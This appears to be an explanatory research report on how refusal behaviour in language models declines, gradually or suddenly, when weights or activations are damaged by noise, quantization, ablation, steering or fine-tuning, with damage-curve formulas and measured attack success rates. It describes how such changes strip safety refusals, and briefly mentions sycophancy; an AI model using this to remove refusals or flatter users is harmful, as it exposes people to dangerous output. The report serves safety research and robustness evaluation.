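# How Trained Safe Behavior in Language Models Fails under Internal Damage: Gradual Decline, Sudden Collapse and Trained Redundancy

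## Refusal, internal damage and the shape of a damage curve

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. The model stores what it learns from this training in the same numbers, called weights, as everything else it has learned, and these weights often change afterwards. A company may compress the model to run it more cheaply, a customer may train it further on its own documents, a faulty memory chip may flip a bit, or a researcher may edit the model on purpose. In this report, internal damage means any change to a model's weights or activations after safety training, whether accidental, routine or deliberate. The change need not be malicious, and it need not make the model worse at its ordinary work.

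Refusal might decline gradually over a wide range of damage, which engineers call graceful degradation. It might instead stay almost intact and then fall most of the way within a narrow range, which is cliff-edge degradation. The difference matters to anyone who deploys an altered model, because tests on mildly altered copies give warning of a gradual decline but not of a sudden one.

### How a model comes to refuse

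A neural network consists of simple computing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. To compute its output, called its activation, a unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Since all units compute much the same function, a network's abilities must depend primarily on its weights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes new activations for every request.

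Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts: attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one, and a larger block of neurons, which then processes the information at each word separately. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, has about eight billion weights in 32 layers, with 32 attention heads in each, so a single head or neuron is a very small part of the model.

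A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A procedure repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but does not make it refuse harmful requests consistently. Developers then add safety training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or collect judgments of which of two answers is better and adjust the weights to make the better one more probable. After this training, the model refuses a harmful request because it gives a higher next-word probability to an opening such as "I can't help with that" than to the start of an answer.

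*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as relatively small but targeted adjustments to the weights. The training doesn't add a separate refusal unit. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the adjustments are concentrated in a few components or spread over many. Companies often also place separate filters around a model, which damage to the model doesn't affect.

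### Kinds of damage

Random noise consists of small random numbers added to the weights or activations. Researchers use it mostly to probe models in experiments, though hardware faults such as flipped bits also change a model's numbers regardless of what those numbers do. Quantization rounds the weights, and sometimes the activations, by storing them with fewer bits, typically four or eight instead of sixteen. Pruning deletes weights or whole components that seem to contribute little.

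Ablation switches off specific components of a model, or erases a specific pattern from its activations, to see which behavior depends on them. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, which pushes its behavior in some direction. Fine-tuning is further training on new data.

These ways of damaging a network are older than language models. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) surveys how psychologists imitated brain injury in small networks by removing connections and units, scaling weights, and adding noise to weights and activations.

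Quantization is routine in deployment, pruning is a normal if less common way to shrink a model, and hardware faults happen by accident. Ablation and steering are deliberate interventions that require access to the weights or to the running model's activations. Customers fine-tune models for innocent reasons, often through a company's own service, but anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune a model for any purpose. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish generic disturbances, including quantization, noise and hardware faults, from carefully engineered procedures.

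### Where the idea of graceful degradation comes from

Engineers worried about failing parts long before neural networks were practical. Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991) trace the study of fault tolerance to John von Neumann's work on reliable computers made from unreliable components. Parhami (1988), in *From Defects to Failures*, dates the term "fault-tolerant computing" to the mid-1960s. He places degradation between the malfunction of a part and the failure of the whole. His example is a car with a weak joint in its brake piping. When the joint breaks, fluid leaks out. For a while the driver only has to press harder, and the brakes have failed only when the car does not stop in time.

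Early neural-network researchers thought that their systems had this property by nature. *The Appeal of PDP* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) describes a toy network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Four input units connect to four output units, and each input contributes a quarter of the activation of every output. If one input unit stops working, every output keeps the right sign but drops to three quarters of its strength. The network still produces the pattern for a rose because no single connection holds the memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with classical computers, in which lost circuitry typically causes catastrophic failure.

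Later work weakened this claim. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories*, from 1989, showed that networks which store patterns "are not by definition fault tolerant", and that their tolerance depends heavily on the kind of fault and on what they have stored. In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, Piuri (2001) simulated errors in layered networks and found that even single errors had a relevant effect on the output. Retraining the damaged network reduced the effect but did not remove it. Any tolerance also has to come from spare capacity, because a network with the minimum number of neurons for its task cannot lose even one, as El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) point out in *When Neurons Fail*.

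Training can help make a network fault tolerant. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, review earlier work which concluded that networks need a suitable training scheme to be fault tolerant. They also warn that a network may tolerate a limited number of faults and then lose performance abruptly past some threshold. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) presents gradual decline as a property of networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. Its test network had two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights.

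None of this settles how refusal will respond to damage. Large language models surely have spare capacity for grammar and common facts, which appear billions of times in training, but this does not guarantee similar redundancy for refusal. Models learn refusal in a short stage at the end of training, and ordinary safety training gives them no practice at refusing with parts missing.

### The damage curve

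To compare cases, researchers need a measured amount of damage, the dose: the size of the noise, the number of bits removed, the share of neurons removed, the steering strength, or the number of further training steps. The damage curve plots the refusal rate on harmful requests against the dose. A convenient formula for it is

R(d) = R0 / (1 + (d/d50)^h)

where R(d) is the refusal rate at dose d and R0 the rate with no damage. The midpoint d50 is the dose that halves refusal, and h is the steepness. Pharmacologists fit nearly the same function to the effects of drugs. The version in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs* has one more parameter, a lower limit, which a damage curve needs too if refusal levels off above zero.

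The steepness h determines how much the dose must increase to take refusal from 90% of its original rate to 10%. Refusal is at 90% when (d/d50)^h equals 1/9 and at 10% when it equals 9, which is 81 times as large, so the second dose is 81^(1/h) times the first. That factor is 81 for h = 1, 9 for h = 2, and about 1.55 for h = 10. Biochemists compute h from the two doses, as in *Effect of magnitude and variability of energy of activation*, where a larger h means a more switch-like response.

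| Dose, as a multiple of d50 | Refusal left, h = 2 | Refusal left, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.1% |

No agreed value of h separates graceful from cliff-edge degradation, and h depends on how the dose is measured. Expressing noise as variance instead of standard deviation halves h for the same model. Midpoints are even harder to compare across kinds of damage, because there is no way to convert bits removed into neurons removed.

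Many studies report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers, instead of the refusal rate. They use this name even when the only "attack" is the damage itself. If every reply is either a refusal or an answer, ASR is one minus the refusal rate. The flip rate is the share of originally refused requests that the model answers after damage.

The same change in attack success rate (ASR) can come with different flip rates, so a small change in ASR can hide many changes in which requests the model refuses. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests before damage and 15 after. If it still answers the original ten, five of the 90 refusals have flipped, a flip rate of 5.6%. If it now refuses five of the original ten, ten refusals have flipped and the flip rate is 11%, although the ASR is 15% in both cases.

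The formula can be applied to data from Liu and colleagues, who added noise to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaled to the activations' own spread, and measured ASR with several scorers. One scorer, which looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply, gave an ASR of 13% without noise, 24% at a noise scale of 0.08 and 32% at 0.10. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that judges whether a reply is unsafe, gave 8%, 19% and 37% at the same levels. If every reply not scored as a success counts as a refusal, the formula yields a steepness of about 3 for the phrase scorer and about 5.5 for Llama Guard 3. These estimates are rough, because two noise doses are just enough to solve for the formula's two unknowns and leave no data to check the fit. Still, the same damage to the same model looks noticeably steeper under Llama Guard 3 than under the phrase scorer, and this dependence on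 the scorer is one of several practical problems of measurement.

Measuring the effect at a single dose reveals little about the shape of the curve. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with steering that increases refusal rather than reduces it. The steering directions had nearly identical effects at high strength, but at moderate strength those related to safety and content policy raised refusal steeply, while those related to a model's limits or to unclear requests raised it more gradually.

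### What "robust" can mean

Parhami remarked that "fault tolerance" means nothing unless we say which faults a system should tolerate. "Robust" needs at least as much care, because people use it for three different properties of a damaged model.

Refusal may start to fail late, or it may fail slowly once it starts, and these two advantages can conflict. If two models have the same midpoint, d50, the steeper one (h = 10) loses its first tenth of refusal at 0.8 times d50, and the more gradual one (h = 2) loses it at a third of d50. The steeper model is the better choice for an operator who knows the dose exactly and can keep it below the point of collapse. The gradual model may be safer for an operator who is unsure of the dose or expects damage to accumulate, because the operator can notice the decline in time to act.

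The remaining property is that refusal lasts at least as long as general ability. A model that loses both together ends up useless, which is a much smaller worry than a capable model that no longer refuses. When Liu and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to four bits, its average accuracy over eleven standard tasks slipped from 68% to 65%, while ASR by Llama Guard's count rose from 8% to 18%. Refusal gave way first there, at least on the face of it. (Guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test, so raw accuracy understates how much ability a model has lost.)

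Under the strongest activation noise, accuracy fell to 52%. The attack success rate (ASR) reached 63% as measured by Llama Guard, but only 23% as measured by the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The HarmBench figure was slightly lower than at the previous noise level. This would fit a model that has stopped refusing but is also losing the ability to give useful harmful answers, though these figures alone are not enough to establish that.

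Most of the evidence concerns refusal in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because outside researchers cannot edit weights they do not have. Refusal is also easy to score, which helps explain why researchers often study it. Liu and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, both from 2024 and small by current standards.

Researchers have done far less testing of honesty and of restraint in agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions), but there are a few related results. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) traces how sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, changes with steering strength in two open-weight models, and finds a steeper curve in Qwen than in Gemma. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) estimates how far such a curve shifts when the same model moves from one deployment context to another.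 If the shift is large, a midpoint measured in conversation may not hold when the same model works as an agent.

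## Why theory allows both gradual and sudden failure

A damage curve is an average over many requests, each with its own level of damage at which the model stops refusing. The model refuses a request as long as its internal score for refusing exceeds its score for complying, and the difference between the two scores is the request's refusal margin. A plain request for bomb instructions probably has a larger margin than an ambiguous question about drug doses.

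### How margins turn damage into a curve

Suppose that damage subtracts the dose from every request's margin. If ten requests all have a margin of 1.0, the model refuses all ten at a dose of 0.8, which leaves each a margin of 0.2, and answers all ten at 1.2. If their margins are instead 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9, the average is still 1.0, but the model answers four requests at 0.8 and six at 1.2. The same damage makes refusals fail suddenly in the first case and gradually in the second, because the refusal rate at any dose is the share of requests whose margins exceed it.

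The shape of the curve therefore depends on the test set as well as the model. A benchmark of uniformly blatant requests may show a sudden collapse where a more mixed one shows a gradual decline. The shape also depends on how fast the margin shrinks as the dose grows. If the loss of margin grows with the fourth power of the dose, as in one proposed law for further training, margins from 0.1 to 1.9 all reach zero within about a twofold range of doses, compared with a 19-fold range if the loss were proportional to the dose.

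Real damage is partly random, so it will not take the same amount from every margin. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, model this case. They study rounding of the key-value cache, the stored activations that a model consults about earlier words, and they treat the rounding error as random noise with an average of zero. A request with margin m then flips with probability

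Φ(−m/σ)

where σ is the size of the noise as it reaches the margin and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is about 5% when the noise is 0.6 times the margin, 16% when they are equal and 31% when the noise is twice the margin. Even ten identical margins would give a fairly gentle slope under noise of this kind.

The formula also has a ceiling. Noise that is as likely to raise a margin as to lower it can never flip more than half of the refusals, however strong it gets. Yet Xu and colleagues measured a flip rate of 91.8% in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, when they rounded its cache to two bits. Either severe rounding also pushes margins systematically downwards, or the automatic judge counted some broken text as compliance. (They have a separate signal-to-noise argument for why refusal can fail before fluency does.)

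Xu and colleagues also suggest, as a heuristic rather than a formal result, that refusal should fail more gradually when many layers contribute to it. If the contributions are independent, the spread of margins grows with the square root of the number of layers, so the collapse covers a wider range of noise. This seems right only for noise measured in absolute terms. If each layer adds something positive on average, going from one layer to 16 makes the average margin 16 times as large but the spread only four times as large. The range would then be narrower when measured as a multiple of the collapse's midpoint.

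### Why the first few words matter so much

A small change in margin can change a whole reply. Suppose the model chooses between a refusing and an answering opening, and the margin is the refusing opening's score minus the answering opening's, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. A margin of 0.1 gives the refusing opening a probability of 52.5%, and a margin of −0.1 gives it 47.5%. If the model always takes the more probable opening, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues, it refuses every time in the first case and never in the second. If it samples from the probabilities instead, its refusal rate falls by only five percentage points.

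The opening words of a reply largely determine the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave models 330 harmful instructions. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step.) Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started the base model's replies with "I cannot", the harmful rate dropped to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it dropped to 2.1%. So a model without safety training can already continue a refusal, and safety training mostly has to supply the beginning.

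Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training along the text of harmful answers, and the two differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. They attribute this to the usual lack of training examples in which a reply begins to help and then refuses, which gives the model little practice at stopping halfway.

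Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive the same pattern from the mechanics of training. Training adjusts weights in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the output. When a model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). After "I cannot help with", the base model already gives high probability to the tokens that continue a refusal, so training on them changes the weights little, and the adjustments concentrate on the opening tokens.

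The proof needs ε to be close to zero. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, but only to around 0.5, where the bound no longer restricts anything. They therefore present the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. The experiments by Qi and colleagues are better evidence that the opening matters, and the theorem plausibly explains why.

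Damage that changes the first few tokens can thus turn a refusal into a full answer, and the model has little opportunity to recover in later tokens. The opening is still an imperfect proxy for the margin. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-probability of the opening "I can't", which covers about 88% of the model's refusals. However, the score correctly ranks a pair of one refused and one answered request only 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

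Reasoning models differ again because they write out a chain of thought before they reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests and five replies from each chain. In all four models tested, the replies varied much less once the chain was fixed, so whether a model would refuse was not fully determined before the reasoning began.

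For requests whose outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought, the first sentence was often decisive in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the outcome settled more gradually as the model reasoned. Such a model may have more chances to correct an early mistake, but there are also more steps at which damage could change the outcome.

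### Is the threshold an artifact of scoring?

If all-or-nothing scoring can turn a smooth internal change into a jump, the sudden collapse may be a product of the metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) raised the same objection about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

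Suppose a model gets each token right with probability q, and the scorer accepts an L-token answer only if every token is correct. If the errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not strictly true, accuracy is about q^L. The same drop in q, from 0.99 to 0.90, then lowers accuracy from 95% to 59% on five-token answers and from 82% to 12% on 20-token answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the correct option first. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with a metric based on the probability of the right answer, the sudden jumps in score disappeared.

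Schaeffer and colleagues also blame small test sets. With 100 requests, a true flip rate of 0.5% will measure as zero more often than not, which makes the early part of a damage curve look flatter than it is.

The same criticism applies to the refusal rate. In the example with ten equal margins, the model still refuses everything at a dose of 0.8, although it has lost four fifths of its margin. A researcher who saw only the refusal rate would wrongly conclude that the damage had not yet had any effect.

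The usual reply to this objection is that the all-or-nothing outcome is often the one that matters. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but the user wants 38. The argument is stronger for refusal than for arithmetic, because someone who receives complete instructions for a weapon has them, however narrowly the model preferred answering to refusing. The objection is correct that a sharp curve does not prove a sharp internal change, but the sudden increase in harmful answers is real either way. It therefore helps to measure the margin too, since it can reveal the weakening before any refusal turns into an answer.

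Some jumps remain even under a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models throughout training on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous measures. On all three, performance began to improve when the training loss, the model's average prediction error, fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not others. These results are about how models acquire abilities, so they are only indirect evidence about damage, but they are a reason not to assume that the internal change is always smooth.

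### What redundancy does to the curve

So far, the refusal of each request has depended on one score. A model might instead have functional redundancy, meaning several pathways that can each produce a refusal when the others are disabled. Suppose there are five pathways and damage disables each independently with probability p. Refusal fails only if all five are disabled, so it survives with probability 1 − p^5.

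| Chance that a given pathway fails | Refusal survives with one pathway | Refusal survives with five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 67.2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 41.0% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 22.6% |

The model with five pathways retains more refusal than the model with one at every level of damage, but its decline is concentrated at high damage. Its refusal rate falls more slowly than the single-pathway model's until about p = 0.67, by which point it has lost only 13 percentage points. It loses the remaining 87 over the last third of the range. Between p = 0.8 and p = 0.9 it loses 26 points, while the single-pathway model loses ten. Its refusal rate falls from 90% to 10% as p rises from 0.63 to 0.98, whereas the same fall in the single-pathway model occurs between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9.

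Redundancy delays failure and makes the later decline steeper, so a redundant model does not necessarily degrade gracefully. A model with one weak pathway may do so even though it performs worse at every level of damage. Kulakov and colleagues draw a similar distinction for neural networks in general, reserving "fault tolerance" for systems that keep working properly when parts fail and treating graceful degradation as a separate property.

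The advantage of having five pathways depends on their failing independently. If a single event disables all five together with probability 0.2, and they never fail otherwise, refusal is lost 20% of the time, exactly as with one pathway. Partial dependence also removes much of the advantage. Suppose a shared event disables all five with probability 0.1, and each pathway otherwise fails independently with probability 1/9, so that its total risk is still 0.2. Refusal is then lost about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.03% if the pathways were fully independent.

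Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause common-cause failure, and it can happen in language models in many ways. Several pathways may rely on the same early layers to recognize that a request is harmful. Fine-tuning can change every weight at once in a coordinated way. Xu and colleagues describe a shared cause in rounding. Each layer passes on a list of numbers, and each position in that list is called a channel. When all the activations in a layer share one scale, the few channels with the largest range of values set the size of the rounding step for every other channel. If five refusal pathways ran through ordinary channels, they would all lose precision together.

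Kulakov and colleagues point out that several faults in a network combine in ways that are hard to predict, so their joint effect is not the sum of their individual effects. Finding five components that can each produce a refusal is therefore not enough to justify the p^5 calculation. Researchers also have to disable the components in combination, using the kind of damage they care about.

### How many neurons can fail

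There are theorems about how much damage a network can take. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui consider a network that approximates some target function to within an error ε′, when the user needs only the looser accuracy ε. The difference is the network's spare accuracy. For a network with a single layer of neurons, they prove that it tolerates the loss of any N neurons, with no retraining, as long as

N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

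where w is the largest weight connecting a neuron to the output.

The proof relies on a neuron's activation being at most 1 in the model. Losing one neuron therefore changes the output by at most the largest weight, w, and losing N neurons changes it by at most N times w. If the allowed error is 0.10, the actual error is 0.04 and the largest weight is 0.01, any six neurons can fail. With a largest weight of 0.03, the guarantee covers only two failures, even if the network has the same number of neurons. The number of neurons alone therefore gives no guarantee, because a network may depend heavily on a few of them unless its weights are small and even enough to spread the computation.

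The bound is tight, so in the worst case one failure beyond it breaks the requirement. The worst case occurs when the neurons with the largest weights fail on an input for which they are all fully active. Smaller weights limit the damage from each failure, but the network then needs more neurons to reach the same total.

In a network with many layers, the errors also pass through every later layer, and at each one the bound multiplies them by the number of working neurons, the largest weight and the steepest slope of the activation function. With 100 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.02 and a slope of 1, the possible error doubles at every layer and is about a thousand times as large after ten. If the slope is a quarter, the possible error halves at every layer. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also show that if there is no limit on the values neurons can send, no network tolerates even one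 neuron that sends arbitrary values instead of sending nothing.

In the single-layer bound, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of failed neurons, so the bound alone does not produce sudden failure. Sudden failure appears when a threshold turns that error into a decision. If the network's output were the refusal margin, a request with margin m would be safe against fewer than m/w failures, and the distribution of margins would again determine the shape of the curve.

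Worst cases are rare when failures are random. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) therefore assumes that each neuron fails independently with a small probability p. Its simplest example is a network that averages n inputs, each equal to 1. The output falls by p on average, however large n is, but the variance is about p/n, so it shrinks as n grows. For p = 0.01, the typical deviation from the average drop is 0.01 with 100 neurons and 0.001 with 10,000. If the network used only one of its inputs, adding more would not reduce the variance.

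Width therefore makes the loss more predictable but not smaller. Greater width could then make refusal fail more suddenly, an implication El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not discuss. In a very wide network, random damage of a given size reduces a given request's margin by nearly the same amount every time, so requests with similar margins flip at nearly the same level of damage. In a narrow network, which requests flip at a given level of damage depends more on chance, which makes the damage curve more gradual.

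El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that computing a network's average error exactly is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known or expected. An exhaustive check would require running the network with every possible set of failed neurons. Under their assumptions, an approximation takes about as much computation as running the network once. Running several copies of the network and taking the median output reduces the risk further. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of copies, but again only if the copies fail independently.

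### Where the assumptions fail for language models

The worst-case theorem applies to networks in which signals pass straight from layer to layer and no activation exceeds a fixed limit. Current language models typically use activation functions with no upper limit. Their attention heads also multiply activations by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how much they can amplify an error. Even if the multilayer bound could be extended to these models, it would probably be useless for one with dozens of layers and thousands of neurons in each, because the error it allows would be far larger than any margin. A language model also takes its own output as input, so a changed first token becomes part of the input for all later ones. Neither analysis includes this feedback loop.

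The probabilistic results require a failure probability of at most about one in a thousand, and removing 1% of a model's neurons already exceeds that limit about tenfold. The results also assume smooth activation functions, neighboring neurons that compute similar things, and total weights that do not differ too much from neuron to neuron. Xu and colleagues found a few channels with far larger activation ranges than the rest. This does not strictly contradict the assumption about weights, but it makes it unlikely that the model spreads its computation evenly across neurons.

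El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that once training has converged, small random failures leave the average loss unchanged to a first approximation. This does not guarantee that a language model will keep refusing harmful requests. The average covers all the training data, and harmful requests are a small share of it, so the model could stop refusing them while its average loss stayed almost constant.

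## Random changes to weights and hardware faults

Random noise is a simple way to measure a damage curve because the researcher does not need to know which parts of the model produce refusal. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. All four kept refusing under small amounts of noise, then abruptly stopped as the noise increased.

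### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues drew a random number for every weight in a model to set the direction in which to move the weights. They rescaled the numbers in each layer so that their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) matched that of the layer's weights. A dose of 0.1 therefore changes each layer's weights by 10% of their overall size. Without the rescaling, the same noise might ruin a layer with small weights while hardly affecting one with large weights.

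Peng and colleagues varied the size of the weight change from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps, where a negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction. At each step they tested the model on 80 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and used a list of stock phrases to identify refusals. The refusal rate stayed at its original level close to the original weights but collapsed farther out, a change they compare to a step function. They named the flat region the safety basin. It also appeared when the classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the replies, and with a second set of harmful requests.

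*AsFT* (2025) later formally defined the basin as all the doses, within set limits, at which the attack success rate (ASR) stays at or below a chosen threshold. The choice of threshold largely determines the basin's width if refusal declines gradually, but hardly matters if refusal collapses suddenly.

In sample replies, Llama-2-7B-Chat solved a simple arithmetic problem and gave a fluent answer to a request about computer viruses when its weights were shifted by −0.25 along one direction. At +0.25, it still refused that request but failed to solve the arithmetic problem. At −0.5 and +0.5, it wrote gibberish.

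The gibberish contained no refusal phrases, so the phrase list would count it as a successful attack. The high ASR at the ends of the range is therefore partly due to gibberish. But refusal also collapsed while the model was still fluent. Peng and colleagues found that it remained fluent up to a dose of about 0.4, and the ASR was already high at some of those doses.

The doses are 0.05 apart, which is too coarse to measure exactly how steep the collapse is. If refusal falls from 90% to 10% of its original rate between doses of 0.20 and 0.25, the steepness h in the damage-curve formula is at least 20. If the same fall runs from 0.15 to 0.25, h could be as low as 9. The collapse is steep in either case, but part of the steepness may arise because AdvBench's requests are all blatant.

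Averaging over directions can also hide a sudden collapse. If refusal collapses at 0.15 in one direction, 0.25 in another and 0.35 in a third, the average falls from 100% to 67%, then 33%, then zero, which looks much more gradual than any of the three curves.

### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarize a basin in one number, which they call VISAGE. They take the maximum possible ASR, 100, subtract the ASR at each sampled dose, and average the differences:

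VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR), over doses where ASR < 100

The doses are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the final score is the mean over three random directions. (In a check with eight directions, the average of three was already close to the final value.)

Including only doses with an ASR below 100 has a large effect. Suppose two models have the following ASRs, which are the same for positive and negative doses.

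| Size of dose | ASR of a model with a cliff | ASR of a model with a gradual decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |

Counting both signs, there are 11 doses, and the differences add up to 500 for each model. A plain average would give both models a score of 45 and so would not distinguish the cliff from the gradual decline. The published formula leaves out the doses at which the ASR is 100, so the model with the cliff scores 500/5 = 100 and the gradual one 500/9 = 56. A model whose refusal collapsed at 0.1 instead of 0.3 would also score 100. The formula thus gives a high score to a deep basin, however narrow. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest separate measures of width and smoothness as future work.

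Models that look about equally safe on an ordinary test can have different VISAGE scores. Without noise, each of the four models answered at most 2.5% of AdvBench's 520 requests. Their VISAGE scores were 90.4 for Llama-3 (with Llama-2's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation), 85.3 for Llama-2, 82.0 for Mistral and either 73.3 or 77.4 for Vicuna, for which the paper prints two values. Those two values differ by about four points, more than the gap between Llama-2 and Mistral, so small differences in the score probably mean little.

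The basin depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. An older Mistral model, version 0.1, scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 with none. Other researchers have since adopted the score. For example, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare ways of restoring refusal after fine-tuning, and the best method scored 56.1.

### Whether capability declines differently

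Peng and colleagues reported that capability, unlike refusal, declined gradually. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. The pattern differed between subjects, but no score dropped as sharply as refusal did. The algebra score reached a peak at a dose of 0.2.

The contrast between the sudden collapse of refusal and the gradual decline of other capabilities may come largely from the scoring. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, point out that earlier capability tests used the probabilities a model gives to the answers, which change smoothly. When they had models write out answers and marked each one right or wrong, they found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as for refusal. Probability-based scoring of the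 same model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced a smooth curve again. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the same objection about emergent abilities, and it weakens the claim that only refusal collapses suddenly.

A capability can decline steeply as the dose increases, as coding does in Qwen2.5-7B. The dose is the size of the noise added to each weight, without rescaling by layer. The model solved 88% of coding problems with no noise, 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005, 11% at 0.0055 and none at 0.006. Its score fell from 90% of the original to 10% with a little less than a doubling of the dose, which corresponds to a steepness of about 7.

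The width of the refusal basin relative to the general-knowledge basin matters more for safety. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two basins were about equally wide, so random noise removed refusal and general knowledge at similar noise levels. In an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, the refusal basin was much narrower, so at some noise levels the model kept its general knowledge but no longer refused reliably.

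Larger models had wider basins. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model with half a billion weights declined smoothly and had almost no basin, while the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Peng and colleagues also found a wider basin in the 13-billion version of Llama-2 than in the 7-billion version. The basins of larger models also had sharper edges, which fits the theoretical argument that random damage has more predictable effects in wider networks. But the models in these size comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and it is uncertain how far the trend extends to today's much larger models.

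Chen and colleagues argue that a basin is more than the effect of a threshold on the model's choice of words. They added noise to Qwen2.5-7B, asked for help with hacking a government database, and always took the most probable next token. The noisy copies worded their replies differently but all refused. This shows that the noise was large enough to change the output, but it does not rule out a threshold, because a refusal margin can shrink a great deal and still be positive while less important word choices change.

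### What a Gaussian basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues say a model has a σ-basin on a benchmark if adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight lowers its average score by at most a small tolerance τ. They report that Qwen2.5-7B has a basin at σ = 0.003, where its average safety score on AdvBench was at least 0.9. They describe a test with 100,000 samples at 99% confidence. Their appendix gives different noise sizes, 0.01 and 0.03, but 0.003 seems the most plausible because the model could no longer solve any coding problem at 0.006.

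A σ-basin leads to a lower bound on safety after any change to the weights. Let p be the average safety score of noisy copies of the original model, and let D be the distance the weights move, which is the square root of the sum of their squared changes. Then the average safety score of noisy copies of the changed model is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

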